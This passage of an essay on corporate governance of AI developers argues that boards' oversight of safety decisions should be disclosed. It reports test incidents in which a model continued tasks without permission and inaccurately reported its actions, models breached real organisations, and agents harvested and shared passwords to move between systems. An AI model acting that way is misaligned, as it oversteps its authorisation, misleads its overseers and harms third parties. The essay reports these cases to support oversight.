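Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests the model had sometimes continued a task without asking permission and had failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a finished model at a commercial cost. It is weaker evidence about the directors, because the explanation came from an employee and concerned the safety team's findings. Management may have made the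 decision alone, which would be to its credit but would not show that the board could have held the model back against management's wishes.

Tests also went wrong at Anthropic, which disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's directors could learn of a failed test from a periodic risk report, from a quarterly update on complaints or from management if it chose to tell them, but under the schedules alone, months could pass before they did. The time between the first breach and the board's first briefing would be as informative as the same figure for OpenAI.

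### The case for confidentiality

Developers have rarely explained why they disclose so little about their boards. OpenAI came closest in May 2024, when it promised to publish an update on the SSC's first recommendations "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security". The companies could make four arguments for disclosing so little.

The security argument is sound for some information. A description of a safeguard that directors think is weak would help anyone who wanted to defeat it, at least until the company had fixed it. Before publishing details, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws its agents had exploited in JFrog's software. But the technical report then described how the agents found passwords, shared them and moved between systems. A company that can safely publish those details can also publish the date on which it told a board committee about the attack. Clem Delangue,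 the chief executive of Hugging Face, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study, even though the agents had broken into his own company's systems, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Directors may also speak less freely if they expect their questions to become public, although directors of Delaware companies already know that shareholders may obtain their minutes in a dispute. This is a good reason not to publish minutes, and no rule on cybersecurity or climate requires companies to do so. The concern does not apply to facts such as how many times a committee met, how many releases it reviewed or how many it delayed.

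Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for not disclosing delays than it looks. News of a delay could help competitors predict when a model will be released, and could move the share price of a listed company. Yet OpenAI announced its training pauses within weeks, and one of its managers explained to a newspaper why GPT-6.1 Astra was not ready. A yearly total of the releases that directors delayed would reveal much less. Publishing it could still do some harm, because investors might press directors who appeared to delay too much, and a committee that had delayed nothing might look for a release to hold back. Kolter testified that nobody had resisted the SSC's requests, but they might have met more resistance if they had been public.

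The last argument against disclosure is liability, which probably explains more of the silence than the other three. If a company states precisely what its directors received and when, shareholders can try to prove the statement false or use it to help show that a director knew of a danger. This risk is real and grows once a company sells shares to the public. But the argument is about protecting the company and its directors, and it does not show that disclosure would make anyone else less safe. Developers that say their own products could cause mass death are poorly placed to rely on it.

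Halden could publish a short account without exposing a safeguard, a director's opinion or a product plan. It could say that its safety committee met five times last year, received the test results for all three major releases at least four days before each release, and asked for one delay of a month, which management accepted. Halden's lawyers would probably object most to the four-day claim, because a shareholder could disprove it with a single email showing that one set of results arrived the night before.
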